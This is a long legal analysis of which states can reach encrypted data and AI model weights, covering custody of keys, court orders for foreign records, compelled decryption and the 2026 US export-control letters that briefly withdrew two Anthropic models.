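In March 2021 a judge of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, considered a challenge to the use of Doctolib for booking Covid-19 vaccinations. Doctolib stored its data with a Luxembourg subsidiary of AWS, in data centres in France and Germany. Associations and health workers' unions asked the judge to suspend the arrangement because American authorities might demand data through the subsidiary's parent company.

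The judge accepted that such demands were possible but refused the request. Doctolib's encryption relied on a trusted third party in France to stop outsiders from reading the data. AWS had promised to contest any general demand from a foreign authority or any demand that conflicted with EU rules. The data covered appointments and identity but not the medical reasons that made someone eligible for a vaccine, and Doctolib deleted the data within three months.

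French custody of the key therefore helped to make the service lawful, but it is impossible to say whether it would have been enough without the other safeguards. The application was also urgent, and the judge considered only whether protection was manifestly inadequate. The judge did not examine how the encryption worked while Doctolib's software was using the data, which is when model weights are also difficult to protect.

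The servers in this case were already in the EU. The key was a safeguard against the power of the United States over AWS's parent company, which rests on the company's nationality rather than the servers' location. The equivalent for a model would be a server in B owned by a subsidiary of a company from A, with a custodian in B holding the key to the data. That custodian could protect B's data from A but could not give B control of A's model without the key to the weights.

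### The same data in two hands

The Court of Justice went further in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the agency could link the codes to the people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, objected that the agency had not told those people that Deloitte might receive their data.

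The Court held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who has them. They remained personal data for the agency, which had the means to identify the authors. Whether they were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether it could reasonably identify the authors. Custody of the linking information can therefore determine whether a holder has personal data under data protection law.

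The agency still should have told people that Deloitte might receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify who wrote them, because the Court assessed the duty to inform from the agency's position when it collected the comments. The Court set aside an earlier judgment in the agency's favour and sent the case back to the General Court.

The Court's reasoning did not depend on the country where the agency kept the linking information. The test is whether a holder has means that it is reasonably likely to use. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about internet addresses, the Court had already counted legal ways of obtaining information from someone else as such means. By analogy, a host without a key might still count as able to decrypt a file if it had a realistic legal way to get the key from the custodian. Keeping the key in another country would then protect the file only to the extent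 that the country would refuse to help.

### Applying the European reasoning to weights

Model weights are not usually personal data, so the GDPR's transfer rules do not usually restrict a developer that sends them abroad. But the European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must consider how easily someone could extract that data. The transfer rules could plausibly cover the health ministry's customised model, which was retrained on patient records. They might also cover an ordinary closed model in state B if it had memorised enough about real people.

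For other models, the European cases have no legal authority and serve only as an analogy. The most transferable idea, from *EDPS v SRB*, is that a file's legal status can depend on what each holder is able to do with it. A future law on weights could treat an operator with an encrypted copy and no key as a storage company, and a custodian that can unlock the copy as a supplier of the model. The Board's distinction between storage and processing would also transfer, as would its requirement that encryption withstand the host government's attempts to break it.

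European law restricts transfers of personal data to protect the rights of the people the data describe. They keep those rights when their data go abroad, which gives the EU a reason to regulate the exporter. That reason does not apply to most model weights, which describe nobody in particular. A state that wanted similar authority over weights would have to pass a law that explicitly based it on something else, such as security or the developer's nationality.

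### Control as a substitute for possession

Property law has long relied on possession, which works badly for something like bitcoin. The public ledger that records every bitcoin is stored on thousands of computers, but only someone with the right private key can transfer a given coin. Lawyers have therefore developed a concept of control, which plays roughly the same role for digital assets as possession does for physical things.

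UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that works on harmonising private law, published its Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law in 2023. To control a digital asset under the Principles, a person must be able to obtain substantially all of its benefit, and must have the exclusive ability to prevent others from doing so and to transfer these powers. Control is a question of fact, so a thief can have it.

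Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that most US states have adopted, uses a very similar test. It covers "controllable electronic records" and lists a cryptographic key as one way to show that someone has the necessary powers. Both texts allow several people to share control, or someone to have control through a custodian.

Encrypted weights fit this test badly. State C's custodian can block one copy, but it cannot run the model or stop the developer in A from benefiting fully from the master copy. If control means control of the model, the developer has the best claim to it, and the key in C contributes very little to that control.

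Under a stricter arrangement, the developer would destroy every readable copy of the weights and leave only one encrypted file and one key to open it. Whoever could use both would have something like control, but transferring it would still be a problem. A bitcoin owner transfers a coin by having the ledger assign it to the recipient's key, after which the old key is useless for that coin. Someone who transfers a weight key can secretly keep a copy, which will still open the old encrypted file even if the weights are re-encrypted under a new key.

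English law has a similar difficulty with files that anyone can copy. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirmed that a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither of the traditional categories, but left the courts to decide which things qualify. In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had provisionally concluded that ordinary digital files should not qualify, because one person's use of a file does not prevent another's. Copyright, trade secret law or contract may still protect weights, but none of these depends on who holds a key.

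### Where a digital asset is

A court hearing a dispute over a digital asset has to choose which country's property law to apply, and may have to decide whether the asset is in its territory. The location of the private key seems a convenient basis for these decisions, because the key is often on one device in one place.

The UNIDROIT Principles do not use it. Under the Principles, the law named in the asset itself applies first, then the law named in the system that records the asset. If neither names a law, the law of the issuer's registered seat applies, provided there is an issuer and the public can easily find out where that seat is. Otherwise, the court applies its own rules. The commentary to the Principles rejects attempts to assign a physical location to an asset that has none.

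Article 12 similarly begins with the law named in the record or in the system's rules. If neither names one, the law of the District of Columbia applies, even if nobody involved has a connection to Washington. The choice is arbitrary, but it lets people know in advance which law applies, which they could not if the law changed whenever someone carried a key across a border.

English judges have tended to locate bitcoin by reference to its owner. In *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), where the claimants said that fraudsters had taken their bitcoin, the High Court located it where its owner was domiciled. In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan* (2022), a High Court judge preferred the owner's residence. He was prepared to locate the bitcoin in England even though the claimant said that hackers had taken its private keys, leaving it unable to use the bitcoin. Both decisions were preliminary,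 and *Ion Science* was heard without the alleged fraudsters.

Two other sources give the key a larger role. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, suggested in a 2019 statement that English law might apply if someone in England controls an asset, for example because the private key is stored there. The statement is influential but not binding, and it lists the key among several factors. In *Cheong Jun Yoong v Three Arrows Capital* (2024), the Singapore High Court located cryptoassets at the residence of the person who controlled the private key.

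| Source | What decides | Effect of moving only the key |
|---|---|---|
| UNIDROIT Principles | The law named in the asset or system, then the issuer's seat | None, unless the court's own rules give it one |
| Article 12 | The law named in the record or system, then the District of Columbia | None |
| English cases | The owner's domicile or residence | None |
| UK Jurisdiction Taskforce | Several factors, including where the key is | Could change the answer |
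| Singapore High Court | The residence of whoever controls the key | None, unless that person moves too |

The builder and custodian who sign a Weight Custody Manifest could borrow from the rules that name a law in advance by adding a clause that chooses which law governs ownership of the encrypted copy and the custodian's duties. This would be more predictable than relying on where the key is located. The clause would bind the companies that agreed to it, but they could not use it to choose which state's export controls or safety laws apply to them.

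The Singapore test comes closest to supporting state C's claim, since the custodian controls the key and lives in C. But if the custodian must follow the developer's instructions, a court could reasonably treat the developer as the person in control and locate the asset in A. The case for treating the custodian as the person in control would be stronger if it could refuse those instructions. Even then, C's connection would come from the custodian's residence, so it would survive if the custodian moved the key to a safe in another country.

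## Orders to hand over data or keys

A custodian based in state C has to obey C's courts wherever it keeps the key. Courts have long used this power over people and companies to get records from other countries. American courts do so through the test of possession, custody or control, which they developed largely in disputes over bank records. Under this test, a record's location matters little if the company can retrieve it. The test conflicts with the assumption that whoever governs the territory where data is stored also governs the data.

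### A subpoena in Miami for records in Nassau

In 1981 an American grand jury investigating tax and drug offences wanted a customer's records from the Bahamian branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank. The authorities served a subpoena on the bank's Miami office. The bank refused to comply because Bahamian law punished such disclosures with up to two years in prison. A trial court held the bank in contempt, and Judge Morgan upheld that decision on appeal in *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings* (1982).

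The bank argued that the United States should have asked a Bahamian court for the records. Morgan replied that this would take time and money and might fail, since Bahamian courts could not order disclosure for an offence that existed only under American tax law. He added that the disclosure would take place in the United States. He found the Bahamian interest in secrecy fairly weak because the secrecy law had many exceptions.

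The trial court used a daily fine to enforce a second subpoena, from March 1983. After the bank had produced almost nothing for seven months, the judge fined it $25,000 for each further day of delay. Judge Fay (1984), in *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings the Bank of Nova Scotia*, upheld the total of $1,825,000 for 73 days. The Bahamian attorney general permitted the release three days before the fine began to run, and the governor of the Cayman Islands, where the bank had more of the records, permitted it three days after the fine began.

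The United States sent nobody to Nassau, so it did not exercise power on Bahamian territory in the way that *Lotus* forbids. It fined a company that wanted to keep its office in Miami. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 279 Subpoenas* cites both rulings as authority for obtaining foreign records even where producing them would break foreign secrecy law. However, Abbell (1987), in *U.S. Court of Appeals for District of Columbia Differs with 11th Circuit*, reported that the appeals court in Washington took a "sharply different view" and refused to make a bank break a foreign country's law on that country's soil.

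Courts also disagree about what counts as control. In a 1959 case, an appeals court held that a bank controls a branch's records if one of its officers could have them sent to head office for any business purpose. According to a legal opinion from the University of Cologne, some American courts now ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain a record, while others ask whether it could obtain the record in practice.

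### Microsoft's server in Dublin

In December 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. The trial court rejected Microsoft's objection and held the company in contempt, according to Carney's main opinion for the appeals court in *Microsoft v. U.S.*

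The appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016. American courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States unless it indicates otherwise, and in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the basis for the warrant, it did not. The court also distinguished the bank cases, because a bank that answers a subpoena produces its own business records, whereas Microsoft was storing messages that belonged to its customer.

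The government asked the Supreme Court to reverse this. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Wall, Blanco and colleagues framed the case around emails that Microsoft controlled and would disclose in the United States, "even if the provider has decided to store that material abroad". As that wording suggests, the best argument for the government's side is that if storage location decided the matter, a company could put any customer's messages beyond a warrant's reach by choosing a different data centre, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the customer.

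Congress settled the dispute by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled. The Court then dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

The CLOUD Act added section 2713 to Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Under this section, a provider must meet its duties to preserve, back up or disclose communications and customer records "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", whether the data is "located within or outside of the United States".

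The section covers providers of electronic communication services, such as email, and providers of remote computing services, which sell storage or processing to the public. The University of Cologne notes that a company providing storage only to its own parent or subsidiary falls outside the second category. A company can also be covered by the law for only some of its data.

American courts can also have jurisdiction over foreign providers. A US appeals court allowed a lawsuit against a German software company that had no American office but had sold to 156 American customers through its website over about three years. A custodian in state C that sells its services to Americans might therefore be subject to an American court's jurisdiction, at least in matters connected with those sales.

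Section 2713 does not let officials demand whatever they like. To obtain the contents of communications they generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause. A provider can also contest an order under section 2703(h), but the U.S. Code makes this route narrow. The provider has 14 days to act, and it must reasonably believe two things:

- The customer is not a "United States person" and does not live in the United States.
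- Disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government".

A foreign government qualifies only if it has a data access agreement in force with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. By early 2025 only Britain and Australia had signed one, according to the University of Cologne. Even then, the court may cancel the order only if disclosure would break that government's law and the interests of justice favour cancelling it. On the second point, the court considers factors such as each country's interests, the penalties the provider faces and whether investigators could get the information another way.

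The University of Cologne slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that German companies currently have no legal protection against such orders. A note in the U.S. Code preserves the older, judge-made practice of weighing foreign interests. A provider facing conflicting American and German law can still ask a court to do this, although the Bank of Nova Scotia's experience is not encouraging.

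### Weights as someone's stored data

Congress wrote these provisions with messages and customer files in mind. Whether they cover model weights depends mostly on whose weights they are and why the provider has them. No published decision seems to settle the matter, so the answers below are inferences from the statutory text.

| Weights | Does section 2713 apply? |
|---|---|
| A developer's encrypted copy, stored with an American cloud company in state B | Probably, because the cloud company stores it for a customer |
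| A health ministry's customised model on an American company's cloud | Possibly, because the company made it by processing records the ministry sent |
| A developer's own master copy | Probably not, but an ordinary subpoena can reach it |
| A supplier's closed model on a customer's server | Probably not, because the supplier does not store it for the customer |

The second row rests on a phrase in section 2703(b) that covers material a provider creates by computer processing of what a customer has transmitted. That describes retraining a model on uploaded records well. But the provision applies only if the provider holds the material solely to store or process it for the customer, so a contract that let the company use the customised model for its own products could take the model outside it.

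American officials do not need the CLOUD Act for the third row. A developer's weights are its own business records, like the bank's records, so a grand jury could demand them wherever the developer keeps them.

All these powers are for gathering evidence. A prosecutor might want a model's weights to prove that someone stole them, or to test whether the model helped commit a crime. Obtaining a copy as evidence gives the United States no general authority over who runs the model in B.

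### Europe's two rules

The European Union has adopted much the same principle for its own investigations. Its e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, covers companies that offer services in the EU, wherever they store the data. A judge or prosecutor in one member state can send an order directly to a company's office or legal representative in another. The company normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Denmark does not take part.

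The regulation covers cloud storage and defines content as any digital data other than subscriber and traffic data. This definition fits a stored file of weights more clearly than the American word "communication" does. A judge must approve an order for content, and the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A provider can object that compliance would break the law of a country outside the EU. Unlike under section 2703(h), it can do so even if that country has not signed an agreement. A court in the state that issued the order then weighs the conflicting interests, so a European judge decides how much weight to give an American law, much as Morgan did with the Bahamian law.

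Article 32 of the Data Act requires cloud providers to guard non-personal data against unlawful foreign government access. It would cover most model weights, and the Act's preamble mentions trade secrets among the interests at stake, so this protection could matter a good deal to a developer that stores weights in Europe.

A provider may comply with a foreign order that rests on a treaty. Without a treaty, it may comply only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific, proportionate and reasoned, and lets a court review the provider's objections and consider the interests that European law protects. The provider may then hand over only the minimum amount of data, and must usually tell the customer first. An American cloud company in Frankfurt could therefore receive a US warrant that Article 32 forbids it to obey. When the Cologne scholars wrote, Germany did not have the agreement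 that section 2703(h) requires, so the company would have had to challenge the warrant under the older test, in which a court weighs the competing interests.

According to the preamble to the e-Evidence Regulation, a provider must produce data even if they are encrypted, but has no duty under the regulation to decrypt them. The CLOUD Act neither requires a provider to be able to decrypt data nor prevents it from doing so. A provider that stores encrypted weights and has no key can therefore comply with both laws by handing over the encrypted data. The preamble to the EU's Data Act lists encryption among the measures a provider can take to prevent foreign governments from accessing data.

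### Making someone decrypt

A state that receives data it cannot read can look for the person with the key. In Britain, Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 explicitly lets authorities order someone to make protected information readable or, in special circumstances, to surrender the key. Someone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or up to five in cases involving national security or child indecency. The Act treats a person as having a key if they have an immediate right to get it from someone else. This test is close to the American idea of control, and a developer could meet it even if its key were in another country.

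In the United States, individuals can sometimes refuse to decrypt data because doing so would incriminate them, but a corporate custodian could not refuse on that ground because companies have no such privilege.

The best-known American case involved Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users. In the summer of 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one of them, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents about American surveillance. A court ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private keys that protected all his customers' connections. Levison first supplied them on paper, in print so small that prosecutors called it largely illegible. An agent would have had to type 2,560 characters without a mistake. The court then fined him $5,000 a day, and after two days he surrendered the keys in electronic form and shut down the service.

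An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014, but only because Levison had not properly raised his main objections in the lower court, so the case is weak authority on whether American law permits an order for a key that opens every user's data. It is better evidence of what such an order can achieve against a small company. The FBI got the keys but lost the chance to monitor the user through a working service.

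A custodian of model weights could face a similar choice, but it would be harder to escape by shutting down. Lavabit's keys protected connections to its service, so ending the service left no more traffic to intercept. A key to encrypted weights would still open existing copies after the custodian shut down, unless the custodian had destroyed the key first. Destroying it after an order arrives could be a crime.

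### Britain's notice to Apple

A company cannot hand over a key it does not have. Apple's Advanced Data Protection creates and stores the keys to a customer's iCloud files on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the files even when it receives a valid legal request. Britain responded with a different kind of order, a technical capability notice. According to the British civil liberties group Liberty (2026), such a notice makes a company change its service so that the state can use its surveillance powers.

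Reports of a notice to Apple appeared in February 2025, and that month Apple withdrew the feature from British users. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing it, although the details of the notice remain secret. Apple has not confirmed why it withdrew the feature. The Record reported that Apple insisted at the time that it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would.

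Britain's order to Apple would give the company the ability to access iCloud customers' data anywhere in the world, according to a court filing reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported a new order that October.

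On 19 November 2026 Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which officials had refused to confirm for almost two years. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), said the tribunal had dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and that Apple had brought a second in July 2026. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, so the tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice was lawful.

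A government spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice only required it to keep the ability to do so, and compared this to a judge authorising a search of a criminal's home. The comparison is partly fair because strong encryption puts some evidence beyond the reach of a valid warrant. But a search warrant affects one home, while withdrawing the feature reduced protection for every British user who wanted it.

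The case is good evidence that customer-held keys work, because Britain would have had little reason to demand a change to a service it could already read through Apple. It also shows that a state can use its power over a company to remove those keys from the product. American pressure seems to have limited Britain at least as much as the law did. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* quoted a British official as saying the Home Office would have to back down because the dispute had annoyed the US vice-president.

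### Testimony in Paris and an opinion for Berlin

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give the American government French citizens' data without France's consent. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. He said Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded and must comply with valid ones.

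Critics of American cloud companies have quoted the answer ever since. It is accurate about the law, but it concerned Microsoft's legal duty to hand over data, not its ability to read data when the customer alone has the key. Microsoft, AWS and Google sell external key products that are meant to limit the provider's ability to read customer data.

Legal scholars in Cologne wrote an opinion for Germany's interior ministry on US access to cloud data, which datenrecht.ch dates to March 2025. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reports that a freedom-of-information request made the opinion public. The scholars concluded that neither a German data centre nor a German subsidiary puts data beyond the reach of US authorities if the American parent company can make the subsidiary hand the data over.

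As the law stood in early 2025, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the United States demand foreigners' data from cloud companies and data centres for intelligence purposes, without a separate warrant for each target. A presidential order also allowed American agencies to collect data abroad without any company's help, by exploiting weaknesses in networks. A key kept in a ministry's safe would protect stored files well against a demand to a company, but less well against an agency that could break into the machine where the files are used.

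The ministry also asked whether an American provider could escape its duties by locking itself out of the data. The University of Cologne concludes that the disclosure duty in the Stored Communications Act probably does not apply if only someone else can decrypt the data. But it adds that American courts can punish a company for failing to preserve evidence it should have expected to need, so a provider that deliberately locked itself out might face fines or criminal penalties.

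The second half of that answer seems overcautious for ordinary customer-held keys. Rules on preserving evidence mainly concern material a company has and then loses or destroys. A provider that never had the key can still preserve the encrypted file and hand it over. The risk would be greater if the provider gave up its access to a key after learning of an investigation.

### Do customer-held keys defeat foreign orders?

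When the customer holds the keys to stored data, an order to the provider often produces only an unreadable file, so the foreign state has to approach the customer. The customer then learns of the investigation and can contest the order in its own courts. If the customer is a health ministry, a foreign judge has little chance of making it decrypt anything. Encryption turns a quiet request to an American company into an open dispute between governments, which few investigations justify.

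The opposing view is that encryption limits only what a company can hand over now, and the company must still obey later orders from its home state. theCUBE Research's *The Sovereignty Litmus Test* considers what would happen if a supplier's government issued a lawful order. A company that runs the attestation service might have to change the approved policy, send out new firmware or release keys. The customer's machine would still be encrypted, but a foreign government could decide what it trusted. The article discloses that its author's firm sells an alternative, systems built on open models, but this does not affect whether the argument is sound.

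theCUBE Research is right about jurisdiction. A court's power over a company comes from the company's nationality, offices and business, and none of these changes when a customer takes its keys elsewhere. But the practical protection does not depend on ending that power. A ministry that wants to keep its stored records private can reasonably accept that American courts have authority over Microsoft, as long as Microsoft has nothing readable to give them.

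The protection is much weaker for data in use, even in an attested TEE whose software the customer approves, because the provider writes the updates. A customer that approves updates without inspecting them relies on the provider's home state not to order a harmful change, but refusing updates leaves known flaws unfixed.

### Whom each state could order

In the four-state example, state A can obtain the weights most easily, by ordering the developer to produce its master copy. State B can take the encrypted file from the operator but also needs the key. If the custodian has a branch in B, B's courts can use the American method of fining the branch until head office sends the key. A custodian meant to withhold a key from B should therefore have no office, staff or valuable business there, which may be hard for a large cloud company. State C can order the custodian to surrender the key, but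 it needs someone within reach who can fetch the encrypted file.

If the developer has destroyed its master copy, A may need the key too. A's courts would then have to decide whether the developer controls the key. A contract that obliges the custodian to follow the developer's instructions probably gives the developer control, because the developer has a legal right to obtain the key. If the custodian can refuse, A would probably need C's help or some power over the custodian. An independent custodian would thus protect the key from A, but the developer would probably lose the carve-out in American export rules.

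The closest equivalent to Britain's notice would be an order to change the approved software. A could tell the developer to produce a new version of the serving program that exports the weights, and to keep the order secret. If the developer alone decides what the key service accepts, the new program will receive the key and pass every attestation check. A Weight Custody Manifest that also requires the custodian's signature is a real obstacle if the custodian inspects the code before signing and has no business in A that a court could threaten.

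## Export controls and the power to withdraw a model

Export controls let a government order a company to withhold something, whereas courts mostly use their power over companies to obtain something. In the four-state example, state A could forbid the developer to supply its model to B, and would not need access to the server, the encrypted file or the key to do so. The United States has claimed this kind of authority over AI models twice. In January 2025 it adopted a rule on weights, which it never enforced. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a private letter about two of the company's newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for every user worldwide.

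### A licence for weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *AI Diffusion Rule* on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the US control list, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

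The entry excluded open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open one. Requiring a licence for weights would achieve little if a rival could download an equally capable model for free. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the licensing requirement for the remaining models applied worldwide.

The rule also extended to weights that had never been in the United States. A foreign direct product rule applies American controls to things made abroad with American technology. The one for weights, section 734.9(l), treated a data centre much like a factory. It covered 4E091 weights produced by a "complete plant", or a "major component" of one, outside the United States if that equipment consisted of advanced chips under American control and the weights were going to a destination within the rule's scope. A foreign developer with no American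 staff or customers could therefore have needed American permission to send its own model abroad, because it had trained the model on those chips. Where it kept the key would have mattered only under the carve-out for encrypted files.

A BIS licence exception let companies with headquarters in the United States or in one of 18 favoured countries, such as Britain and Japan, store such weights in most other countries too, provided the site met security requirements for protecting weights. Countries under US arms embargoes remained off limits. The exception thus depended on the company's home state, the host state and the site's security, and all three had to qualify.

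BIS also worried that customers might send weights abroad. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a warning to American cloud companies about training an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm. The training would happen entirely in the United States, but the subsidiary could then pass the weights to its parent.

### Unenforced but still law

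Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule.

A year later, GAO decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that telling officials to ignore a regulation for everyone was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in force. It advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case and could decide to enforce the rule after all.

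That uncertainty lasted until November 2026, when BIS issued an interim final rule that formally rescinds the old one. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, the rescission takes effect on publication in the Federal Register. After that, no entry on the US control list covers closed model weights as such.

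### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It launched Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, and the Commerce Department intervened days later.

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence for any export, reexport or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States counted as foreign persons. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other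 models remained available.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what prompted the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could yield a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find too.

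On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore that model to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so the public still had neither model.

A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The two sides settled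 these terms privately, and no published regulation contains them.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government before release. Asked about developers that decline to cooperate with the government before a release, Kessler said they now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). His answer makes the framework sound less voluntary.

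### Is using a model an export?

BIS can use an "is-informed" letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, without publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The department had not previously used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

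The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cites two provisions rather than the powers concerning weapons of mass destruction that Just Security had guessed were its legal basis. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign spies might well want these models, but finds no precedent for using that provision against every foreign person regardless of country. It is hard to see how the risk of a model reaching Russian military intelligence justifies denying access to a Canadian law firm.

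A larger difficulty is what, exactly, Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three possible targets.

| Target of the control | Whom it would affect | Fit with existing law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic's foreign staff, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Good, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain, for example, working attack code | Arguable, if the answer is information necessary to develop or use a controlled item |
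| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, because export controls had not traditionally covered remote use of American software |

A control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights stay on the developer's servers when people use a model over the internet. A control on dangerous answers would have had to identify the answers and the controlled items involved. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter identified neither and instead named the two models and required a licence for them. To shut out foreign customers, the department had to treat access itself as an export.

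BIS had said otherwise in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. It took the view that a foreigner who uses software on an American server, without receiving the software or its code, has not received an export. The regulations support the same conclusion for foreigners inside the United States, because only a "release" of controlled technology or source code to them counts as an export. A Fable user sees answers but not weights, so there seems to be no release.

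The government's best reply is that selling a model's answers gives away some of the technology if someone can use them to train a close imitation, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Skilled engineers can work backwards from object code, the form that a computer runs, to something like the source code, yet the regulations let a company give object code to a foreigner in the United States without treating it as an export. The comparison is persuasive for users in the United States but less so for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For users abroad, the objection rests mainly on the three advisory opinions.

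The department may have had one other option, ECCN 4E091, which covered model weights. Harvard Law Review treats the entry as no longer in force by June 2026, but if Pillsbury is right, it was still law and Lutnick could have cited it. It would not have helped him much, because he wanted to stop people from using a model whose weights they never received.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would close the gap by letting BIS control foreigners' remote access to items under the export regulations. The bill was still pending when the June controls ended. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The bill alone is weak evidence, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, but their reading matches what BIS had been telling companies since 2009.

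### The lawsuit and the November rule

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its litigation software on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute. Legion also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

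The government withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to block. No court appears to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export. The next developer to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty, probably with only hours to decide. Anthropic complied first, and a customer brought the case. A company with a good legal argument may still prefer to comply, because violating export law can bring criminal penalties and a successful challenge takes months.

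BIS has since acted on remote access to chips by regulating their sale, so it does not have to call the remote use an export. Under the November rule, a seller of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Wiley's lawyers say that the rule narrows the older position without overturning it entirely. The rule concerns computing power and seems to leave the status of access to a model as it was after the June letter.

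### Claude on classified networks

The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models while the Pentagon was arguing in court that it could not rely on the company. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might withdraw a model at any time because of its views on AI safety, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reported in May.

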